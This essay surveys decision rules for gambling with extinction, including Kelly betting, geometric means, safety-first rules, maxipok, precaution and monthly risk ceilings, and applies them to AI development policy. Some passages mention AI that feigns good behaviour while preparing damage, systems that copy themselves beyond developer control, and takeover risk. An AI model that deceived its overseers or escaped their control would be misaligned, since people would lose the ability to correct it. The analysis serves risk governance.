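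They also set a limit that matters for extinction. Their method depends on a gamble affecting what the player can do afterwards, as gambles normally do. They say they did not develop it for cases such as a coin toss after which the player will drop dead. In a gamble with extinction, only the losing outcome ends the player's future, but if it occurs, there is no later period over which to average growth.

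Harwood applies the idea to ethics. He proposes that someone who judges actions by their consequences should consider choosing the option with the highest geometric mean of whatever they care about, such as the number of people alive. In his thought experiment, a wizard offers a planet of a million people a choice between a population that stays constant forever and one that follows the 1.5/0.6 coin, tossed once each generation. After 300 generations of tossing, the expected population is more than two trillion, but the typical population is less than one person, which in practice means extinction.

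Sharing can bring the geometric mean closer to the expected value. Harwood imagines a large society in which everyone takes the 1.5/0.6 gamble independently and the winners give half their gains to the losers. Winners end up 25 percent ahead and losers 15 percent behind. The expected gain is still 5 percent, but the geometric mean is now about 1.03, so a growth maximiser would take part. If everyone shares everything, each person receives the expected value. He thinks this can't be done when the gamble is with a whole planet, because there are no other Earths to share the result with.

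Expected-value theorists can accept that there is only one Earth and still ask why the typical history should count for more than the rest. Harwood's appeal to growth explains what geometric averaging achieves over many rounds, but it does not show that a person who prefers a small chance of a vast population is mistaken. Harwood concludes that each average gives attractive answers in some cases and unreasonable ones in others.

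### Fairness and the independence axiom

Garrabrant (2022) uses the term "geometric rationality" for a family of methods that tend to maximise the geometric mean of "natural features" of the world or of the person choosing. The family includes Kelly betting and Nash bargaining, in which two parties choose the agreement with the highest product of their gains. That product is very low if either party gains almost nothing, so the method favours agreements that benefit both.

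One of Garrabrant's examples in defence of this family is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice rates Atlanta at 10 and both Boston and California at 5. Bob rates Atlanta at 3, Boston at 10 and California, where he may get a job he would love, at 30. If only Atlanta and Boston are available and the couple maximise the product of their ratings, they choose Boston, which scores 5 × 10 = 50 against 10 × 3 = 30 for Atlanta. Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that they will go to California, and they must choose a fallback for the other 20 percent. With Atlanta as the fallback, their expected ratings are 6 for Alice and 24.6 for Bob, with a product of about 148. With Boston, they are 5 and 26, with a product of 130. The couple therefore choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants.

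This breaks the independence axiom, under which an 80 percent chance of California could not reverse the choice Garrabrant's couple make between the other two cities. Someone might try to exploit them by waiting until the California job falls through and then offering Boston for a small fee. The couple refuse because they are still following the plan they considered fair at the start. This is the resolute choice that Thoma discussed, and it lets them avoid the money pump.

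*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that draws on the work of Peters and his collaborators, makes the general argument using a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. He showed that independence follows if people carry out their plans and judge each later choice only by what is still possible. A person who does the first but not the second can therefore violate independence without falling for a money pump. According to the essay, someone who commits to maximising growth over a whole series does this.

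Kelly betting on its own is less radical. As long as no outcome is zero, ranking gambles by the geometric mean is the same as ranking them by the average logarithm, which satisfies all four axioms. A zero outcome can break the independence axiom. If one gamble has a better geometric mean than another and both acquire the same 1 percent chance of ruin, both means drop to zero and the preference between them disappears. The essay's growth maximisers can also break the axiom by changing their utility function when the type of repetition changes.

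The essay also cites a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people choose a guaranteed one million euros over a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. Together these choices violate independence, but the essay defends them as rational because only the first choice involves giving up a certainty.

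Even if that defence succeeds, it does little to support the case for the geometric mean. If a person has any other savings, no outcome leaves her with zero, so choosing by the geometric mean of her total wealth would satisfy independence and rule out the usual pair of answers. If "nothing" did leave her with zero, both gambles in the second choice would have a geometric mean of zero, and the rule would give her no reason to pick the five million.

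Some critics think the idea of a geometric mean of utility is confused. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* includes the objection that utility is, by definition, the quantity whose ordinary average a person's choices maximise. On this view, a Kelly bettor is just an expected-utility maximiser with a logarithmic utility function. Harwood replies that two people can agree completely about how good each outcome is and still disagree about how to choose between gambles. His reply works if goodness can be measured independently of choices under risk. The lives in his examples provide such a measure, but utility in the technical sense is defined by those choices, so there is no separate measure to average.

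### Critics of ergodicity economics

Peters and his collaborators now call their programme ergodicity economics, and many economists reject it. In a 2020 letter to *Nature Physics*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang disputed its value as an account of how people behave. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, cites them for the charge that the programme misunderstands expected utility theory and for criticism of its main experiment.

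Toda's argument starts with an investor who divides her money between a safe asset and a risky one whose price moves continuously. In his model the "mean minus half the variance" formula is exact. To maximise growth, she should put a share (μ − r)/σ² of her wealth into the risky asset, where μ is its expected return, r the safe return and σ² the variance. The standard economic answer is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures her risk aversion. The two agree only if γ is 1, which means she has logarithmic utility.

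If a risky asset has an expected return of 7 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, and the safe return is 2 percent, a growth maximiser invests 125 percent of her wealth in the risky asset, borrowing the extra 25 percent. An investor with a risk aversion γ of 3 invests about 42 percent. Under the growth rule, every investor facing these returns should borrow, however much she dislikes losses.

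That disagreement would not persuade anyone who has already given up expected utility, so Toda rests his case on the objection that the programme makes too few predictions that could turn out false. He grants that the portfolio rule is one, but describes a person who lives for three periods, earns an uncertain income, and has to decide how much to spend and invest. Economists can solve this problem with standard theory once they specify her preferences and income. Toda sees no sign that they can do the same with ergodicity economics, and he complains that it has added little to what Kelly already knew.

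Peters and Adamou (2018) provide material for a reply in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, especially in a version dated September 2026. They extend the theory beyond simple addition and multiplication to a broad class of ways in which wealth can change, and derive the utility function that a growth maximiser would appear to have in each case. A square-root function, for instance, fits wealth whose fluctuations grow with it, but less than proportionally. They can therefore predict that the same person will show different attitudes to risk when her wealth changes in a different way, and they say that an experiment could refute this.

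That seems to rebut the charge that the theory is untestable, but it doesn't resolve the three-period problem, which is about when to spend money as well as how to invest it. Someone who cared only about the long-run growth of her wealth would never have a reason to spend any.

### Betting in the laboratory

In the main experiment, run in Copenhagen, Meder and colleagues (2021) had about 20 volunteers choose between gambles on two days. On one day, gains and losses were fixed sums of money, and on the other they were proportions of the player's current wealth. If attitudes to risk are a stable personality trait, the same utility function should fit both days. The growth theory predicts nearly linear utility for fixed sums and nearly logarithmic utility for proportions. The volunteers became more averse to risk when gains and losses were proportional to wealth, and their estimated utility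 functions were close to the ones that maximise growth.

The group was small, and Toda notes in his 2023 critique that this was the only experimental evidence Peters cited in his best-known article. Peters and Adamou now cite further experiments and call the evidence for such shifts robust.

A person's attitude to risk is hard to infer from her bets. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, studied this problem by simulating players with known utility functions, which ranged from linear to roughly logarithmic. In each round, a player chose between a known return and a random one, and the gambles ranged from additive to roughly multiplicative. As the players grew richer, those with different utility functions began to make the same choices. Unless gains and losses grow in proportion to wealth, each gamble becomes small compared with what the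 player owns, and a cautious player has little reason to refuse a good one. An experiment may therefore fail to distinguish its volunteers' risk preferences if it lets them get rich.

Better experiments could show that people adapt to the gambles they face, but not that they should. Most people's answers to Allais's puzzle violate the independence axiom, and the axiom's defenders treat this as a common mistake. Conversely, even if volunteers had ignored the difference between additive and multiplicative gambles, following Kelly's formula would still have made them richer in the long run. Laboratory gambles also risk only modest sums, so they provide no evidence about how anyone would or should treat the end of the world.

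### Kelly bets on civilization

The blogger Scott Alexander applied Kelly's rule to AI in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He was responding to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared opponents of AI to the anti-nuclear campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s. Those campaigners were sure they were saving the world, but in Aaronson's view they made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel, which helped cause climate change. Alexander agrees about nuclear power and sees the same pattern in the review of medical research and in restrictions on housing construction.

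Alexander has two reasons for treating AI differently from other technologies. First, people may judge a case on its details. If Osama bin Laden opened a laboratory to build a supervirus, nobody would have to let him continue just because earlier fears about technology were exaggerated. Most technologies fail in limited and predictable ways, but a faulty AI might pretend to work well while preparing to do as much damage as possible. Since opponents of every technology claim that it is an exception, Alexander adds a second argument, based on betting, which he considers closer to his real objection.

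Alexander imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet once a day, at even money, on a coin that she calls correctly 75 percent of the time. He warns that his mathematics may contain errors, and a few of his figures need correcting. Betting everything for five days leaves an average of $7,594, which he rounds to $7,500. Betting $1 a day leaves an average of $1,002.50, not $1,008. He is right that she has a 76 percent chance of losing everything within five all-in bets. Over 50 bets the chance is about 99.99994 percent, slightly less than he suggests, and a gambler who won all 50 would have more than a billion billion dollars. He correctly recommends betting half her money each time, which leaves the median gambler with $2,531 after five days.

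He concludes that we should never bet everything at once, even on excellent odds. He thinks science and technology are excellent bets and that civilization should accept nearly all of them. Leaded petrol, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer were losing bets, but society mostly recovered, and the gains from other inventions were much larger. A technology that could destroy the world is different because betting on it risks everything.

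Alexander doesn't conclude that nobody should ever build AI. Any new technology has some tiny chance of ending the world, and he puts the chance for the first vaccination at 0.000000001 percent. He would also find it depressing if humanity never tried to build AI and died of something else a century or two later. But he wants people to treat bets like AI separately from other technologies. If the world tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a few people die in accidents and everyone else prospers. With ten technologies like AI at the same odds, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone dies.

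That last figure is correct if the ten attempts are independent, but it results mostly from the even odds. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of disaster, the world would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving all ten.

### A stake that cannot be divided

Alexander explains well why a record of successful gambles with limited losses doesn't justify a gamble with everything. It is less clear that Kelly's rule supports the rest of the argument. The rule gives the share of their money a gambler should stake at given odds. In a gamble with extinction, the stake is fixed at 100 percent, but people can change the probability of losing. Safety research might cut that probability from 10 percent to 1 percent, but a loss would still take everything.

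With the stake fixed at 100 percent, the formula allows only a bet that is certain to win. It would therefore rule out both the first vaccination and a coin toss with the planet at stake. Alexander sensibly allows the vaccination, but to do so he has to compare the size of the risk with the benefit, and Kelly's rule provides no way to do that.

A developer might try to divide the stake by releasing a system to only a few users or in one country. This helps if it limits the damage, as it would with a faulty medical tool. If the feared failure is a system that escapes its limits, a small release may make disaster less likely, but it doesn't make the disaster smaller. Money is easier to divide, so a company with a 60 percent chance of doubling whatever it spends on a training run, and a 40 percent chance of losing it, could follow the Kelly rule and spend a fifth of its capital. The rule therefore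 suits the company's finances much better than the risk to everyone else.

### The problem with zero

Harwood points out that any risk of extinction makes the geometric mean zero, so a 1 percent chance of extinction with a 99 percent chance of doubling the population ties with a 99 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of doubling. The rule would rank all realistic plans for AI equally, because each of them, including building none, leaves some risk of extinction from one cause or another.

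Harwood repairs the rule by replacing zero with a tiny fraction ε of the present population and comparing two options as ε approaches zero. The option with the lower chance of extinction then always ranks higher. The geometric mean of the outcomes without extinction matters only if the chances of extinction are exactly equal.

This removes the ties but produces extreme caution. Harwood compares the certain loss of 99.9 percent of the population with a gamble that carries a 1 in 10^100,000 chance of extinction and otherwise increases the population to any size one likes. The repaired rule ranks the certain loss higher, and it would justify any sacrifice short of extinction for even the slightest reduction in extinction risk. Almost nothing of Kelly's idea remains, because growth and variance now matter only when options carry the same extinction risk.

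Another way to avoid the problem is to deny that extinction is worth exactly zero, perhaps because animals would survive or because life exists elsewhere. Whether a gamble is worth taking then depends heavily on how much value would remain. Suppose a gamble doubles all value with a probability of 99 percent and otherwise destroys everything except a small remainder. The gamble raises the geometric mean if the remainder is more than 1/2^99 of today's value, or about one part in 10^30. If the chance of disaster is 10 percent, the remainder has to be more than one part in 512. So a growth maximiser who believes that extinction would leave nothing refuses a 1 percent risk however large the gain, but would accept it for a doubling if they believed that a billionth of today's value would survive.

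Value elsewhere has the same effect. Under the geometric mean, Cowen's 51:49 bet is unacceptable if Earth contains everything of value, but becomes attractive if Earth contains less than about 4 percent of it and the rest is safe. Harwood gives a similar case in which a captain's decision depends on distant people he cannot affect. Two fleets of a million people each have lost contact, and 500,000 people in the captain's fleet are in danger. He can save 40,000 of them for certain or take a 10 percent chance of saving them all. If the other fleet has perished, the geometric mean is higher for the certain rescue, at 540,000 survivors against about 536,000 for the gamble. If the other fleet is intact, the geometric mean across both fleets is higher for the gamble, at about 1,544,000 against 1,540,000.

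Harwood admits that this looks absurd but thinks it may be partly right. He suggests that humanity might reasonably become more careful if it learned that it was alone in the universe, and might take more risks if it learned of many similar civilizations. Someone could share that instinct without believing that the discovery of life in a distant galaxy should decide whether a company may release an AI system.

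## The case for putting survival first

Kelly's rule sets the size of a stake, so it is little help when everything is always at stake. Someone who puts survival first instead sets a limit on the probability of ruin over the whole series, rejects every plan that exceeds it, and chooses the remaining plan with the largest gains.

Limiting the chance of ruin lowers expected value. In the earlier example of a world worth 1,000 that can gamble repeatedly for a gain of 20 at a 1 percent risk of ruin, expected value peaks at 1,210 after 49 gambles, with a 39 percent chance of ruin. A planner who accepts at most a 10 percent chance of ruin stops after ten gambles, with an expected value of 1,085. Stopping there reduces expected value by about a tenth and the chance of ruin by three quarters.

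Ruin is permanent, but a world that stops early can start again if someone finds a safer way to gamble. The limit also protects a planner who has underestimated the value of the future. If the future is actually worth 2,000, a gain of 20 never justified a 1 percent risk of ruin. Both planners were then wrong to gamble, but the one who stopped after ten gambles took less risk than the 39 percent chance of ruin accepted by the one who maximised expected value.

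### When a long series can be survived

Suppose the rounds are independent and round n carries a chance of ruin pₙ, which is always below 1. The chance of surviving every round is the product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

This product is above zero if and only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. This condition is the round-by-round version of the cumulative hazard condition that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use.

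Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of surviving n rounds is at most e^(−s), where s is the sum of the first n risks. If s grows without limit as n increases, the chance of survival falls to zero. If s stays bounded, the risks after some round add up to less than one half. The chance of ruin in a set of rounds is never more than the sum of their risks, so the chance of surviving all those later rounds is at least one half. Only finitely many rounds come before them, and each leaves some chance of survival, so the chance of surviving every round is above zero.

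The table compares three developers. The first takes a 1 percent risk with every release. The second starts at 10 percent and halves the risk each time. The third also starts at 10 percent, but its risk is 10 percent divided by the number of the release, so it falls more slowly, to 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on.

| Releases | Constant 1% | 10%, halving each time | 10% divided by release number |
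|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% survive | 90% survive | 90% survive |
| 10 | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 69 | 50% | 81% | 61% |
| 300 | 5% | 81% | 53% |
| Without end | 0% | 81% | 0% |

The developer that halves its risk starts out ten times as dangerous as the one with a constant risk, but from the 21st release onwards it is more likely to have survived. The third developer also gets safer with every release, but its risks still add up without limit, so it will eventually be ruined.

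In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) expresses a falling risk as an equivalent number of years at the starting risk. By this measure, an endless series of releases whose risk starts at 10 percent and halves each time is about as dangerous as two releases at 10 percent.

Eubanks also considers survival through copies. Suppose someone stores data on hard drives that each have a 50 percent chance of failing in a year. She adds one drive every year and rebuilds any that fail from those that still work. The data then has about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever, although the drives never become more reliable. This works only if the drives fail independently. If an event that destroys them all, such as a comet strike, has a constant yearly chance of happening, the chance of lasting forever falls to zero. AI companies are not backups like these, because a failure at one could ruin everyone.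 Each additional company can therefore add to the danger.

The same reasoning gives a risk budget for a finite series of releases. A developer willing to accept a 10 percent chance of ruin over 300 releases can accept about a 0.035 percent chance on each. If it accepts a 5 percent chance on the first release, it can accept only about 0.018 percent on each of the others.

### Four rules for avoiding ruin

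The economist A. D. Roy proposed his safety-first rule for investors in 1952. An investor decides what return would count as a disaster and chooses the portfolio least likely to fall below it. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, state the rule with the further condition that expected final wealth must not be below the disaster level.

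Under Roy's rule, if returns follow a bell curve, the investor should choose the portfolio with the highest value of (m − d)/s, where m is the mean return, d the disaster level and s the standard deviation. Suppose a loss of 10 percent would be a disaster. A portfolio with a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percent scores 3, which means a 0.13 percent chance of disaster. One with a mean of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 11 percent scores 2, which means a 2.3 percent chance. The investor should therefore choose the first, although it earns less than half as much on average. With other distributions, the shape also matters. Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, finds that an investor with an objective adapted from Roy's does not always favor a distribution with rare large gains.

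Because Roy's investor minimises the chance of disaster, she will give up any amount of profit for a slightly safer portfolio. If cash cannot lose 10 percent, she can hold only cash. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent might be to release nothing.

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed that humanity should maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok. He counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a world that gave up advanced technology for ever might fail by this standard.

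Bostrom's argument relies on expected value. If the future could contain vastly more lives than the present, even a small reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost any other benefit. Maxipok is then a shortcut for an expected-value calculation in which survival matters most. Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb. As a strict rule, it would demand the same extreme sacrifices as Harwood's repaired geometric mean. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Every option carries some risk of extinction, so someone who followed maximin would have to act as if extinction were near.

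Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose that nobody should take an action that might cause irreversible harm on a global scale unless it is scientifically near-certain to be safe, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes it. They argue that if a one in ten thousand risk of ruin seems reasonable once, it will seem just as reasonable the next time, and someone who keeps accepting it will eventually be ruined. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This conclusion is too strong, because it holds for a risk that recurs at a steady rate but not for one that people take once or that shrinks fast enough. At a steady risk of one in ten thousand per round, half of all histories end within about 6,900 rounds.

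They also argue that permanent harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But this makes a 1 percent chance of ruin as bad as a 99 percent chance, the same problem that zero creates for the geometric mean. Their argument about evidence is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on infinite harm or endless repetition. People usually learn from a disaster and prepare for the next one, but they can't do this after ruin. Doubt about a scientific model is therefore a reason for more caution, because it makes very bad outcomes more likely as well as very good ones.

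Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary principle narrowly. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis sufficient for a small number of nuclear reactors, because engineers have studied nuclear accidents extensively and the damage, though possibly terrible, would be regional. They would apply the principle to genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and crossbreed with wild ones and because so many people eat them. Someone who thinks farmers could withdraw a harmful crop in time would disagree. By the same test, cost-benefit analysis is enough for an AI system whose failures affect only its users, but if a system might copy itself beyond its developers' control, they would need to be nearly certain that it is safe.

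A numerical risk ceiling allows some risk but limits how much. Such ceilings are common in other industries. The think tank CFG examined the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries and found that government agencies commonly define acceptable levels of risk after weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm.

The four rules can lead to different choices in the same situation. Suppose a developer can release a powerful AI system with a 0.5 percent chance of ruin or a weaker one with a 0.3 percent chance. If it releases neither, a less careful rival will create a 0.4 percent chance of ruin.

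| Rule | Treatment of ruin | When gains count | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy's safety-first rule | Minimise its probability | Among equally safe options | Weaker system |
| Maxipok | Maximise the chance of avoiding it over the whole future | When they affect that chance, or to break ties | Weaker system |
| Ruin-based precaution | Take no action that might cause it without near-certainty of safety | For every other action | Neither system |
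| Ceiling of 1 percent | Keep its probability below the limit | Whenever the risk is below the limit | Powerful system, if it brings larger gains |

In this example, precaution leaves the world in more danger than the weaker system would, because the developer has to justify acting but not the consequences of holding back.

### A cap of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project illustrates how a risk ceiling might work with the example of a 1 percent monthly cap. Several outside assessors, with the same access to a company as its employees, would estimate the existential risk from its operations over a set future period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require it to stay below the cap. The group thinks this would probably be the best of its four proposals for slowing AI development, but it would take longer to prepare and be harder to carry out well.

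Even with a limit of 1 percent per company, the risk accumulates quickly. The table gives the chance of ruin if every company is exactly at the limit and their risks are independent.

| Period | One company | Three companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 30% | 45% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% | 60% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% | 78% |
| 5 years | 45% | 84% | 95% |

The figure of 1 percent comes from the group's worked example, in which risk assessment reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent. The group says this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month if there are three companies. At that level, their combined risk would reach 40 percent after 17 months. If the slower pace stretched the period to 30 months, the average would have to be below 0.6 percent. The group would set the legal maximum above the average, because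 the early months probably carry less risk than later ones.

The group suggests basing the target on what the United States could achieve alone if other countries did not regulate adequately. It does not claim that 1 percent is a safe level. Converted to an hourly rate, the cap is about 14,000 times the American limit for catastrophic aircraft failures.

A permanent cap of 1 percent a month would also fail the finite-sum condition, so a cap can put survival first only if it is temporary or becomes stricter. If regulators halved it every year, three companies that always ran at the cap would still have about a 51 percent chance of eventually causing ruin. The number of companies matters as much as the cap on each. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, points out that risk management discussions often focus on individual companies, although society bears the risk from all of them.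 To keep the combined risk of three companies at 1 percent a month, regulators would have to limit each to about a third of 1 percent.

### A ceiling and a deadline together

A regulator may want to limit delay as well as danger, so that a foreign rival does not take the lead. Gan uses a model to test whether one policy can meet both a ceiling on the monthly hazard from all companies combined and a deadline for every level of capability. The deadline is 12 months after that level would arrive at full speed. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need roughly that long to catch up if American development halted.

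The model covers the AI Futures Project's 18-month run from automated coding to AI that outdoes top human experts. At full speed, a lab spends half its computing power on improving AI, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Its hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S),

where S is its stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard of the current system and of every later one. At full speed the hazard starts at about 0.005 a month and ends at 1.2, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

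Gan sets the ceiling at 4.92 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and works out in four steps what the two promises require.

1. Without safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore cut the hazard 57-fold, or by nearly six halvings.
2. A lab learns fastest if it devotes all its computing power to safety research. This is 20 times the usual share, but because of diminishing returns it produces knowledge only 2.7 times as fast. Each halving takes 2.9 months.
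3. At that speed, a 57-fold cut takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the 18 months of a full-speed run and 12 months of delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 divided by 30), even 30 months would be too short.

A regulator who cannot rule out such low productivity cannot guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline. Pausing or rearranging the research does not help, because the lab still has to produce the same amount of knowledge before the deadline. Even 57 percent is optimistic, since a lab that used all its computing power for safety research would have none left to build the final system.

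Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. For the first year, the lab does only safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples by the end of the year. The lab can then repeat the full-speed development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Between 57 and 69 percent, the model does not show whether any plan would let the lab keep both promises.

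At 69 percent productivity, this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the standard full-speed scenario. Customers get no service for the first 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value AI services would have given them over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a plan with 7.5 months of initial learning also leaves an 8 percent risk, but customers lose only 4.1 percent of that value. Both plans depend on lessons from early systems remaining useful for later ones. If half of those lessons became useless, the year-long plan would need safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

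A regulator who cared only about the ceiling could drop the deadline and wait. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, a rule that slows development just enough to meet the ceiling causes a delay of 25 months. If it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months.

The ceiling on monthly hazard does not by itself keep the total risk low. Staying at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the full-speed run. The plan above has an 8 percent chance because its hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. Someone who puts survival first should therefore limit the total hazard as well as the monthly rate, and Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would do this directly.

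The numbers in the scenario are judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the year of delay, the three companies, and the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent, and described its risk figures as examples. Gan then calculated that, for a 12-month pause to produce that fall, each month of safety research would have to reduce all later hazard by 8.3 percent. The other results depend on this assumed rate.

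Gan also cites lower forecasts of the danger. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures do not change the model's productivity requirements, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 25 percent, a 12-fold cut would be enough, and safety research would need to be at least 35 percent as productive as assumed instead of 57 percent.

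### The risk of doing nothing

Critics of survival-first rules point out that refusing a gamble can also be dangerous. Suppose the world has a 0.1 percent chance of ruin every year from other causes. A new technology would reduce this to 0.01 percent, but introducing it carries a one-time 5 percent risk of ruin. Over 20 years, the chance of survival is 98 percent without the technology and 95 percent with it. Over a century, it is 90 percent without and 94 percent with. Someone who wants the best chance of surviving for any period longer than about 57 years should accept the technology.

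Maxipok handles this case well because it covers the whole future. Taleb and colleagues would reject the technology because its safety is not nearly certain. They regard the Earth's natural risks as practically zero because life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But that record doesn't show that we are safe from dangers people have created recently, such as nuclear weapons. If those dangers remain constant, ruin is eventually certain, so long-run survival may require some risky action to reduce them.

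Rivals complicate the comparison further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that develops AI as fast as it can. A monthly ceiling in the leading country then makes that country less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world as a whole, because it slows the leader late in the process, when the rival can catch up with very capable systems of its own. The AI Futures Project responds that the United States could slow down for a limited time and speed up again if China came close, though it would prefer an international agreement.

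Delay also adds state hazard. In Gan's first model, if safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts the computing power available for improving AI raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Defenders of putting survival first can accept this and count the risks of delay along with the others. That makes it harder to compare policies, but they would still be comparing chances of survival.

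### Measuring the hazard

A ceiling on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a company is below it, and nobody has a reliable way to do that yet. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) think that AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to assess the risks. They propose adapting methods from nuclear power and aerospace, in which assessors trace the possible paths to an accident. A few safe releases can't show that a company is below the ceiling, because they provide little evidence about a risk as low as 1 percent.

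The AI Futures Project acknowledges many of these problems. The outside risk report it gives as an example contains no numerical estimates of risk. Companies would press assessors for favourable answers, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. The event that assessors are supposed to predict is also hard to define. If it is defined as AI killing a billion people, governments may no longer be able to intervene by the time it happens. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive losing the power to switch off the company's data centre, is more useful but vaguer.

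Disagreement between assessors creates another difficulty. If three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.2 and 5 percent, the equally weighted average is nearly 1.8 percent and the company fails. If regulators used the middle estimate instead, it would easily pass. Taleb and colleagues would see the disagreement as a reason for caution. That is a fair argument for stopping the company, but it makes the exact level of the cap matter much less than who the assessors are and how their estimates are combined.

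Regulators could instead set rules for how companies use their computing power, which auditors could verify more easily than a probability of extinction. Another proposal from the AI Futures Project would require companies to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, with the results published. Gan points out that fixed shares make the pace of development predictable but leave the danger uncertain, whereas a ceiling on the danger leaves the delay uncertain. The AI Futures Project adds that constant shares would gain most of their extra time while systems are still fairly weak, when extra time matters least.

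### Whether a strict limit forbids everything

None of the four rules has to require a zero chance of ruin, which no plan could meet. Taleb and colleagues exempt risks they consider negligible, maxipok is a rule of thumb, and a ceiling allows a stated amount of risk.

Any cap above zero on the risk of ending the world creates a sharp boundary. Under a 1 percent cap, a company may take a 0.99 percent risk for a trivial profit, but it may not take a 1.01 percent risk to cure every disease. This jump violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The cap also gives a company already below it no reason to become safer.

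A defender can reply that the limit is a rule for institutions, like a speed limit, and not a precise moral boundary. Companies and governments that judged each case separately might keep finding reasons for an exception, and the exceptions would add up to the long series of small risks the limit is meant to prevent. This is a good reason to have a limit, but it does not determine where to set it.

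It is also unclear who should decide how much risk is acceptable. The 166 experts who responded to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. AIGI recommends considering the benefits of AI releases alongside the risks, although it thinks researchers need better measurements before they can compare the two. Following that recommendation also requires deciding how much risk a given benefit is worth, and the principle of putting survival first does not answer that question.

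## The case for pricing extinction risk against AI's gains

Economists who study AI have tried to work out how much risk a given benefit is worth. They treat extinction as a very large but finite loss, so a large enough gain can justify a small enough chance of it. People already make such trades with their own lives, for example when they take a dangerous job for higher pay. Pricing the risk avoids the sharp boundary that a ceiling on risk creates and gives every developer a reason to become safer.

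The planner in these models is an imaginary decision-maker who maximises people's expected utility. Unlike the risk-neutral planner who compares a gain with pF/(1 − p), she values extra money less as people get richer.

### How curvature limits the price

Most of the models use one family of utility functions. If c is consumption, with today's level set at 1, utility is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

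or ū + ln c when γ is 1. Extinction has a utility of zero, and the constant ū reflects how good it is to be alive. The number γ measures the curvature of utility, or how fast extra consumption loses value. Each time consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three quarters if γ is 2.

Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which makes today's utility 6. If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7. Unlimited wealth would raise utility by a sixth, so the planner would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction to get it. If γ is 3, the limit is 6.5 and she would accept at most a one in 13 chance. If γ is 1, utility has no upper limit, and enough growth can justify any risk short of certainty.

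### When to switch AI off

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how far a society should use a technology that brings both fast growth and a risk of extinction. Gilson (2024), in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, describes the simplest version, in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but also has a 1 percent chance each year of ending the world. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the income it has gained.

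If growth is g, the yearly hazard is δ and AI runs for T years, consumption reaches e^(gT) and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximise e^(−δT) × u(c). Another year of AI adds about g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption, and costs about δ × u(c) in expected losses. She should stop when the two are equal:

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

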